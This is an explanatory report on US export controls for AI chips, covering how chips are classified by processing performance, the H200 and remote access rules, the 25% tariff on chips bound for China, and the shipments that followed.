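# US export controls on AI chips and the executive orders on data center construction

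## Who makes these rules and how they bind

Companies train and run AI models on specialized processors, usually called AI chips, which they install by the thousand in data centers. The United States restricts who abroad may buy the most capable chips or rent time on them, with China as the main target. It also uses presidential orders to speed up data center construction at home, mostly by telling federal agencies to issue permits faster and to open federal land.

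The chip export controls and the data center orders serve one policy, which is to build computing power at home, sell it to partners and deny it to rivals. The administration of President Donald Trump set out most of this policy in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a later science program, the plan lists nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up American innovation, build AI infrastructure at home and lead in diplomacy and security. That same month, Trump signed an order to promote exports of "full-stack" American AI, meaning chips, models and software sold as a package. The newest chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to keep certain foreign actors from using computing power based on US technology against US security. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of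 the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls.

These aims conflict. A chip that an American company sells to a partner country can end up with a Chinese buyer, or it can stay there while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. Much of the recent rulemaking is meant to allow these sales while preventing both outcomes.

### Orders, regulations and guidance

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The January 2025 order that produced the AI Action Plan is typical. It gave the president's science, AI and national security advisers 180 days to write a plan with the heads of other agencies, and it required nothing of companies (Federal Register, 2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a June 2026 order on AI security that also directs agencies, in this case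 to protect government systems and work with private firms. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) likewise works through agencies to speed up federal permits. A developer who ignores it breaks no law but doesn't get the faster treatment.

Most executive orders do not bind companies. The exceptions are mostly sanctions orders, which rest on emergency statutes and forbid Americans to deal with named foreigners. A new president can cancel an old order with a signature. Trump used the January 2025 order to reverse AI policies of the Biden administration.

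The chip controls are regulations, which bind companies. An agency writes a regulation under powers that Congress has granted in a statute, and a company that breaks it faces penalties. Federal agencies normally have to propose a rule, take public comments and wait before it takes effect, but Congress exempted export controls from those steps. BIS could therefore file the remote access rule for public inspection on November 16, 2026 and bind companies to it from November 19. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Lawyers call this kind of rule an interim final rule. It binds at once, but the agency may revise it after reading the comments.

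An agency issues guidance to explain how it reads its own regulations. Guidance adds no legal duty, but a company that ignores it takes a risk. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) points to three BIS guidance documents from July 2024 to May 2025 that foreshadowed the theory behind a large penalty in July 2025.

The Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation on AI chip sales worldwide, shows why the form matters. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. An announcement cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule remained in the official text, and Morrison Foerster describes a long period of uncertainty over whether the parts that repeated older BIS guidance still applied. As late as August 2026, the official definitions still referred to the rule's control on AI model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). BIS formally rescinded the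 rule only in November 2026.

### The statute and the reach of the regulations

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act, which Trump signed on August 13, 2018, as part of the annual defense bill. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) sets out the relevant sections. Section 1753 lets the government regulate exports and later movements of goods under US jurisdiction. Section 1754 lets it list foreign persons and end uses that it considers a threat and restrict what reaches them. Section 1762 exempts its rules from advance notice and comment. The act also authorizes BIS to work abroad, where its officials can investigate, check a buyer before granting a license, and verify after shipment that the goods are where they should be.

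Under this act BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, or EAR, which fill parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Their reach is wide. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the EAR cover:

- everything inside the United States, including goods only passing through
- every item of US origin, wherever it now is
- foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content (generally 25% by value, 10% for a few embargoed countries, and no minimum at all for some sensitive goods)
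- certain foreign-made goods that are the "direct product" of specified US technology or software

The last two categories explain how a chip can leave a factory in Asia, never touch American soil and still fall under American rules.

Most ordinary goods fall under the EAR but can be exported without a license. To find out whether an item needs one, an exporter looks it up on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and one or more reasons for control, such as national security. The exporter then checks those reasons against the destination in the Commerce Country Chart, which generally shows whether a license is necessary, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Country guidance*. Other requirements depend on the customer or how the item will be used, and these can apply even where the chart shows no license requirement.

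### Licenses and how officials review them

A license is authorization from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a particular export or other regulated activity. BIS's *Part 772*, the EAR's list of definitions, distinguishes it from a license exception, a standing permission in the regulations to proceed without applying if the transaction meets stated conditions. A seller using an exception decides for itself whether the transaction qualifies and is responsible if it is wrong, while a seller that needs a license has to wait for the government to decide.

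A rule that requires a license usually also sets the standard officials use to review applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant shows why its case deserves different treatment. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the buyer, the item, the use and the safeguards, with no presumed answer. Case-by-case review is less restrictive, but BIS could refuse every application and still be following the policy. The H200 rule of January 2026 opened case-by-case review to some chip exports to China, and the remote access rule uses the same standard, so BIS's record of approvals is a better guide to the effect of both rules than the text of the regulation.

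When Commerce, State, Defense and Energy disagree about an application, it goes to an Operating Committee, which Commerce chairs and on which all four vote. A committee of assistant secretaries sits above it and decides by majority. If BIS intends to deny an application, it sends the applicant a letter of intent to deny with its reasons, and the denial follows 45 days later unless BIS accepts the applicant's response.

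### Export, reexport and transfer

The controls still apply to an item after its first sale. If an American company ships a server full of controlled chips to a data center operator in Malaysia, that is an export. If the operator later sends the server to Vietnam, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the operator instead sells it to another Malaysian firm, that is an in-country transfer. Each of these can require its own license.

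BIS defines an in-country transfer as a change in either end use or end user within the same foreign country, so an operator who puts a server to a different use may have made one without moving it. An item shipped through a third country counts as an export to its final destination, so routing goods that way does not help a seller. "Export" also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This is called a "deemed export", and it matters more for chip designs than for finished chips.

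Rented chips are awkward to regulate through export controls because they stay put while a customer in another country sends in data and receives results. BIS's remote access rule therefore ties the license requirement to the hardware. A company needs a license to ship chips, transfer them or change their use when it knows that the data center will supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

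### What counts as "knowledge"

That last requirement depends on what the company "knows". A control based on destination applies whatever the seller believes, so a chip that needs a license for China always needs one. But a control based on end use generally applies only when the company has "knowledge" of that use. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the term broadly, to include both positive knowledge that something is so or is substantially certain to happen and "an awareness of a high probability" of it. Officials may infer such awareness from a company's conscious disregard of facts it had, or from its willful avoidance of facts it could have had.

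A seller who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking is in no better legal position than one who asked. Controls that depend on what the seller knows are probably weakest when a customer deceives the seller convincingly, because the seller is then in a much better legal position.

The regulations don't specify how high a "high probability" must be. In *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not" and adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would presumably have made knowledge easier to prove. The current definition still has the old phrase, but BIS has started to rely on it more. On July 28, 2025, the Justice Department and BIS announced a $140 million resolution with a maker of chip-design software over exports to China. Carlson notes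 that the BIS part was based on what the company had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability, and not only on what it actually knew.

### Country groups

The EAR sort foreign countries into lettered groups, which determine who can use which license exceptions and, in many rules, who needs a license. Group A contains members of the multilateral export control regimes and some other trusted destinations. Countries in Group B qualify for several exceptions and face relatively lenient review. Group D contains countries that raise particular concerns, with a numbered column for each concern: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). Group E contains state supporters of terrorism and countries under a unilateral US embargo. The groups overlap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement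 No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* lists both Israel and Taiwan in A, B and D.

For AI chips, the key column is D:5, which includes China (with Hong Kong, for export control purposes), Russia, Belarus, North Korea and others. BIS takes the list from the State Department's arms embargo list, which prevails if the two differ, so a State Department notice about arms sales can change the reach of the chip controls. Macau is not on the embargo list, so BIS adds it by name, and the phrase "Country Group D:5 or Macau" recurs throughout the chip rules. Several of those rules also cover companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so they treat a Singapore firm with a Beijing-based parent like a firm in China.

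### The rules in order of date

BIS imposed the first broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022 and widened them in October 2023. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the Diffusion Rule and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which concerns factories that make advanced chips for other companies. On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration released the AI Action Plan, and Trump signed three orders: one on federal permits for data centers, one on exports of American AI, and one against what the White House calls "woke AI" in the federal government.

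The H200 rule, named after an Nvidia chip, followed on January 15, 2026, and the remote access rule on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term expansion of the controls since 2022, though it came "in fits and starts". The H200 rule doesn't fit that description well, because it made some sales to China easier.

### Why the newest rules refer to "Super Intelligence"

The remote access rule uses the term "advanced Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" for AI chips. In a footnote, BIS attributes the wording to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on September 29, 2026. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) quotes the order's requirement that the executive branch "shall use the terms 'Super Intelligence' and 'SI'" in place of the older ones. The order sets no date for the switch and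 does not change documents already issued.

The order also leaves the law's substance unchanged, because it defines Super Intelligence by reference to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, likewise concludes that legal definitions stay the same for now. The president's science adviser had until November 28 to propose legislation with a new definition. AI developers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but the chip rules don't depend on whether one exists. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported in December that some agencies were still writing "AI", and the remote access rule refers technical questions to the director of BIS's "AI, Computers, and Telecommunications Division".

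## How the rules decide which chips are controlled

An exporter classifies a chip before considering where the chip is going or who wants it. For AI chips, the classification depends mainly on computing power and computing power per unit of chip area. A data center chip that scores high enough falls under ECCN 3A090, the control list entry for advanced AI chips, and a server built around that chip falls under a related code.

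### Total processing performance

AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results to a running total. BIS measures how fast a chip can do this with a figure called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

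TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip could theoretically perform per second. The formula doubles this number because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations on their data sheets. An exporter can therefore usually multiply the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length.

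The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies (the longer length, if they differ). On most AI chips, halving the bit length roughly doubles the speed, so TPP is about the same whichever format the maker advertises. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800, the most important threshold, with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If different formats give different TPPs, the highest one counts. If the chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

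Many AI chips can skip some multiplications by zero, and their data sheets often list the higher speed that results, labeled "with sparsity". BIS counts only the speed without sparsity. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its H200 with sparsity, which is 1,979 trillion without it. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of 15,832.

### Performance density

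Chip designers could easily get around a limit on TPP alone by making smaller chips. The H200's processor is a piece of silicon, called a die, with an area of about 814 square millimeters. If Nvidia split the design into four separate chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4,800, and a customer could buy four and wire them together.

BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimeters. Each of the four small chips would have the same density as the full H200, about 19.4, which is above the strictest threshold of 5.92.

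The applicable area includes only logic dies, the parts that calculate, and only those made with non-planar transistors, the raised structures used in more advanced processes. Memory in the same package doesn't count, so adding it doesn't lower a chip's density. A designer can lower the density by using more silicon than the chip needs, but this is expensive. The density test also applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Ten chips with a tenth of the H200's performance each would have a TPP of 1,583 apiece, so neither test would restrict them, although linking that many small chips reduces speed and uses more power.

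### The thresholds

ECCN 3A090 has two paragraphs for processors, .a for the most capable and .b for a band below them. A chip falls into a paragraph if it meets both conditions in any one row:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

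(A third paragraph, .c, covers high-bandwidth memory.) These thresholds come from the February 2025 text. BIS has since amended other parts of the entry, but Morrison Foerster mentions no change to the thresholds in its overview of the November 2026 rule.

The entry covers any kind of processor, including graphics processors, Google-style tensor processors, custom chips and reprogrammable chips, but the maker's intended use affects how a chip is controlled. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers is outside both .a and .b if its TPP is below 4,800. If its TPP is 4,800 or above, the entry covers it, but under the February 2025 text it could qualify for a license exception. That text made the same exceptions available for data center chips in .b but not for those in .a.

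Nvidia sells the RTX 4090 to gamers, but 3A090 covers it because it has a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia then made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which has a TPP of about 4,700 and needs no license under that entry.

### Where real chips fall

The table applies the formula to five data center chips, using the makers' published peak speeds without sparsity. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and its figures are for Nvidia's standard eight-chip server. Memory bandwidth, how fast a chip can read data from its memory, isn't part of the classification.

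| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | below both paragraphs |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | 6,000 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | 3A090.a |

The H200, the MI325X and the B200 are all far over 4,800, so their density doesn't affect whether they are controlled. The MI325X is just under 21,000, the ceiling for case-by-case review of some sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips below that ceiling.

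The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, which is below the 4,800 minimum in the first row of the thresholds and the 2,400 minimum in the third. It is above the 1,600 minimum in the other two rows, so whether they apply depends on the chip's density. The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimeter die as the H200, with much of its computing power disabled, so its density is about 2.9. Those two rows require at least 5.92 and 3.2, so the H20 doesn't meet the criteria in any row.

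### Chips designed to fit the limits

Nvidia designed the H20 with the export limits in mind, and it wasn't the first such chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first controls on advanced AI chips and computers containing them. Under that rule, 3A090 applied only to chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100, then Nvidia's main data center chip, met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a link of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

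Nvidia responded with the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same computing power as the A100, but Nvidia reduced the speed of its link to other chips to 400 gigabytes per second, which was enough to remove it from the entry. Nvidia did the same with its next generation, selling the H800 in China in place of the H100. Chinese companies could therefore buy chips that calculated as fast as the ones BIS had restricted and were slower only at passing data to each other.

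In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the test for link speed, so slowing a chip's link no longer helps it avoid the controls. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old paragraph and its four subparagraphs with the simpler 3A090.a and .b. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that BIS described the package as closing loopholes in the 2022 controls. The package took effect on November 17, 2023, and brought both the A800 and the H800 under 3A090.a.

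Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. This time it cut the computing power and kept the fast memory and links.

### What peak performance leaves out

TPP doesn't measure how quickly a chip can read its memory or exchange data with other chips, and for some AI work these matter more than peak calculating speed. When a language model generates text, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each new word or part of a word. An H20 can read a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, or 70 gigabytes, about 57 times a second. An H100, whose memory runs at about 3,350 gigabytes per second, can read it about 48 times. For a single user, the H20 could therefore generate text faster than the H100 with about 15% of its TPP.

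That comparison makes the H20 look better than it is. Operators usually serve many users at once, and a chip can use the weights for all of them each time it reads them, so calculating speed matters more. Calculating speed also matters a great deal in training, where the H20 is much weaker. But training a large model also requires linking thousands of chips, and the H20 has the same 900-gigabyte-per-second link as the H100.

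Chips with the same TPP can also differ in practice. The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, although the H200's memory is over 40% faster.

The US government began to address this gap in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the H20 would now need a license for export to China, as would any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. The H200 rule of January 2026 combines its TPP ceiling with a limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second on "total DRAM bandwidth", the combined speed of a chip's connections to its memory. Applicants must also report the chip's link speed, but the rule does not limit it.

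One advantage of TPP is that a seller can calculate it from the chip's specifications before a sale. Speed on real tasks depends on the model, the software and how many chips the customer connects, none of which the seller controls. A peak figure is also hard to understate, because BIS assumes the highest speed the maker claims in its manual or brochure. For sales under the H200 rule, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the specifications before each shipment, though it may test a sample from a batch.

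This is a good argument for using specifications instead of benchmark results, but a weaker one for using TPP alone, because memory bandwidth and link speed are specifications too. The H200 rule requires the laboratories to confirm both, so BIS evidently thinks they can be checked.

### Servers and other products that contain the chips

Most customers buy AI chips already installed in circuit boards, servers or whole racks, and the rules classify these products by the chips they contain. ECCN 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a 3A090 chip, and its .a and .b paragraphs correspond to those of 3A090.

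Some products already fall under another entry for a different reason. A server with built-in encryption, for example, may fall under 5A002 or 5A992, the entries for encryption products. In 2022 BIS covered such products with a general phrase that included any other listed item that met the performance limits. The 2023 revision replaced the phrase with ".z" paragraphs in nine entries. A server in 5A992.z is an encryption product that also contains a controlled AI chip, so the AI chip controls also apply to it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists 3A090.a and .b, 4A090.a and .b, and the related .z items as the products that need a license when they go to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country.

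The test applies to each chip, not to the whole machine. A server with eight H20s has a combined TPP of 18,944, more than a single H200, but 4A090 doesn't cover it because none of its chips meets the limits. A gaming chip that 3A090 excludes also doesn't make the computer containing it controlled under 4A090 or a .z paragraph. BIS does add up TPP in the remote access rule, which sets a threshold of 12,000,000 for the combined TPP of the chips in a data center that serve restricted companies.

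### How the rules reach chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia and AMD design their AI chips largely in the United States, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan. US law applies to these chips, even those that never enter the United States, through the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets out this version in *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*.

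The product must belong to the controlled family, which means 3A090, 4A090 or one of the listed .z paragraphs. It must also have at least one of two links to American technology. Either it is the direct product of listed technology or software under US jurisdiction, such as certain chip-design software, or it came from a factory where a "major component" is itself the direct product of listed American technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Since advanced chip factories everywhere depend on some American machines, nearly every advanced AI chip probably meets this condition, whoever designed it.

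The rule also used to have a destination test. In the November 2024 version, a foreign-made chip came under US jurisdiction only if the company knew it was going to certain countries or to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or if the chip had another specified link to such a company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* rewrote that provision in January 2025 to apply worldwide. The November 2026 rule rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule but, as Morrison Foerster points out, kept the worldwide scope.

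The chips are subject to the EAR worldwide, but not every sale requires a license. A German company, for example, can normally buy H200s from Taiwan for its own use without one. But the chips remain under the EAR in Germany, so the company needs a license to send them on to China. This worldwide jurisdiction also supports the remote access rule, which applies to data centers anywhere.

### US content in foreign products

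A foreign product can also fall under the EAR if its share of controlled US content exceeds the permitted level, known as the de minimis level. Under the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the seller must calculate this share by dividing the fair market value of the controlled US content by that of the whole product, without reducing either value for depreciation.

Only U.S. content that is controlled for the destination counts toward the de minimis limit, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. In a server bound for China, an American-made AI chip counts, but an ordinary American power supply usually doesn't. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content*, the general 25% limit applies to China. If a foreign-made server costs $400,000 and contains $300,000 of American-made AI chips, the controlled share is 75%, so the Export Administration Regulations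 (EAR) apply. In a $2 million machine, the same chips would make up 15%, so the machine would not be subject to the EAR under the de minimis rule, although it might still be under the foreign direct product rule.

AI chips account for so much of an AI server's price that few AI servers are likely to qualify for the de minimis allowance. Under the remote access rule, a company can't use the allowance if it knows that American-made AI chips are headed for a data center the rule covers, however small the chips' share of the finished product.

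## Selling AI chips to China

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the US government blocked sales of a fairly weak AI chip to China, agreed to allow them in exchange for a share of the revenue, and then made it possible to sell China a chip with nearly seven times the computing power. The Chinese government has let in only a small part of what the US approved.

### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025, the government began to require a license to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for chips and supplies it could no longer use. In July, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses. AMD announced the same for the MI308, its own chip for the Chinese market.

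In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales in exchange for the licenses, and said he had first asked for 20%. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation to carry out the arrangement. There was also little revenue to share, as Nvidia's H20 sales came to only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on July 31 over alleged security risks in the H20, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it.

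On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received a 25% cut. He left out Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The change followed a summit with President Xi Jinping and, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

### What the H200 rule requires

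Under the H200 rule, in effect since January 15, 2026, an applicant gets case-by-case review only if it certifies that it meets a list of conditions. Otherwise the presumption of denial still applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the rule to add about 100 license applications a year.

The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X is less than half a percent below the TPP limit, which suggests that BIS chose the limit with that chip in mind. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

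BIS's summary of the rule also limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it. The regulatory text doesn't repeat that date. Instead, BIS asks applicants how many units they have shipped to American customers and whether the specifications have changed since launch, so it isn't entirely clear how BIS would treat a chip released later with the same performance.

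Several conditions put American buyers first. The applicant has to show that there is enough supply in the United States and that no export will delay an existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It also has to certify that production for China won't take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. This is hard to promise because TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so orders for China compete with American ones when those production lines are full.

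Sales to China also can't exceed half of American sales of the same chip. BIS measures sales in combined TPP, which for a single model is the same as counting units, from the chip's first US shipment to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American users, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. A chip sold only in China would have an allowance of zero, so companies can't use this policy for products designed just for that market. The cap doesn't limit China's total across models, since each eligible model has its own allowance.

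Other conditions concern who will use the chips. The buyer can't be a military or military-intelligence user, work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, or appear on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. The buyer also can't give any such party remote access to the chips. The applicant has to tell BIS how the buyer screens its customers and protects the site. It must also list any customers from China, Russia, Iran or five other places who will rent the chips.

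A buyer that rents out computing power also may not, unless BIS agrees, pass the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user that the license application didn't disclose. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing the weights of such a model, as several have done with earlier models. But most of these assurances come from the Chinese buyer, and the American exporter has limited means of checking them.

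A laboratory must test the chips before each shipment, and the buyer has no influence over the tests. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, cannot be controlled by a company from China or another D:5 country, and cannot gain anything from the sale except its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason, and the exporter must then find another one to remain eligible for case-by-case review.

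All of this applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny a license when a company wants to ship an H200 to China from Taiwan, Singapore or anywhere else abroad. It also presumes denial when a company headquartered in China wants the chips for a data center in another country. On paper, then, ByteDance, the Beijing-based owner of TikTok, has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in China than for one in Malaysia.

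### How the government collects 25%

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia would normally have no reason to bring chips for Chinese customers to the United States. Under the H200 rule, however, only exports from the United States qualify, and the laboratory has to test the chips there. Nvidia therefore has to import the chips first, which allows the government to charge a tariff on them.

Trump imposed that tariff, set at 25%, on January 14, 2026, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security (Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, 2026). According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the tariff covers a narrow set of chips, and products containing them, "not intended for use in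 the United States".

Chips for American data centers are therefore exempt. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Additional tariff imposed on imports of some semiconductors* lists them first among the exemptions, which also cover repairs, research, startups and government use in the United States. An American cloud company can import an H200 for its own servers and pay no tariff, while Nvidia owes 25% on an identical chip that is only passing through the United States.

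Importers who re-export goods can usually get back most of the duty, a refund called drawback. Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* notes that this tariff allows no drawback. If it did, the Treasury would have kept almost none of the duty on a chip imported for testing and then sent to Shenzhen. Companies can also often avoid duty by handling goods in a foreign-trade zone, an area on American soil that customs law treats as outside the customs territory. The H200 rule seems to prevent this too, because the testing must take place inside the customs territory.

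A tariff, unlike a share of revenue, is due when the chips enter the United States, whether or not a Chinese customer ever receives them. In the quarter ending October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data center products to China. If customs officials valued them at the selling price, the tariff would have been about $600 million.

### Whether the payments are legal

The Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act also forbids the government from charging a fee to consider a license application.

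The 15% arrangement looked vulnerable on both grounds. A company that has to pay to get a license has little choice, so the payment is hard to defend as voluntary. The government may charge exporters for a service if the charge roughly matches the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on how much the exporter used the harbor. A share of chip revenue has the same defect, since a $1 billion order doesn't take BIS a hundred times as much work as a $10 million one.

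The tariff probably avoids the ban on license fees, because customs officials collect it under a different statute and it isn't a charge for considering an application. Whether it violates the Constitution's Export Clause is a harder question. The government can argue that the tariff is a duty on imports, since the chips enter the country and the importer owes the money before any export begins. Critics can cite *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), in which the Supreme Court read the clause to cover duties that the government charges because someone exports goods or intends to. This tariff falls almost entirely on chips that are about to leave. It also treats importing these chips as a threat to national security, which is odd because the government itself requires companies to import them for a test, after which they leave again.

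The critics seem to have the better argument on substance, but someone has to sue. Nvidia and AMD are the obvious plaintiffs, but they would be challenging the terms on which they get their licenses.

### How many H200s China has received

By May 2026, the United States had approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company may buy up to 100,000 chips, so the ten could buy up to about a million in total. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

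Very few Nvidia H200s reached China at first. Kessler told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) found that more buyers had licenses but deliveries remained negligible. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By early November, several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

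AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. Chinese officials had told companies in July that they could buy limited quantities for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. They wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference, the work of running a finished model. The buyers can't run the chips in Hong Kong because the city lacks the electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

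The figure of 600,000 chips, which comes from two unnamed people, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kessler said in his July testimony that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong combined (also covered in Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). If he was right, nearly all of the stockpile must have arrived after mid-July. But Nvidia's licensed sales that quarter were $2.4 billion, which spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Even at $20,000 a chip, those sales would account for only 120,000 chips. Perhaps Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of the chips as sales, or some came through other sellers, or the estimate is too high.

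On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and that its forecast included no further sales. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) also quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security concerns were bringing major changes to the company's market.

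### Arguments for selling

Supporters of sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that Huang told senators in December that China should be able to buy earlier generations of American chips so that it keeps relying on American infrastructure. Much of that reliance comes from software. Programmers use Nvidia's CUDA tools to write for its chips, and moving that software to chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, takes time and money. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they have to switch anyway, and Huawei ends up with a mature platform that it can also sell abroad.

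Beijing appears to agree that buying American chips would make China dependent on the United States, and it limits H200 imports for that reason. This weakens the argument for sales, which can create dependence only if Beijing allows the imports.

Chinese companies themselves would buy more. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them, much Chinese AI work will keep running on Nvidia's software even without H200s. The dependence argument therefore supports selling weaker chips more than it supports selling the H200.

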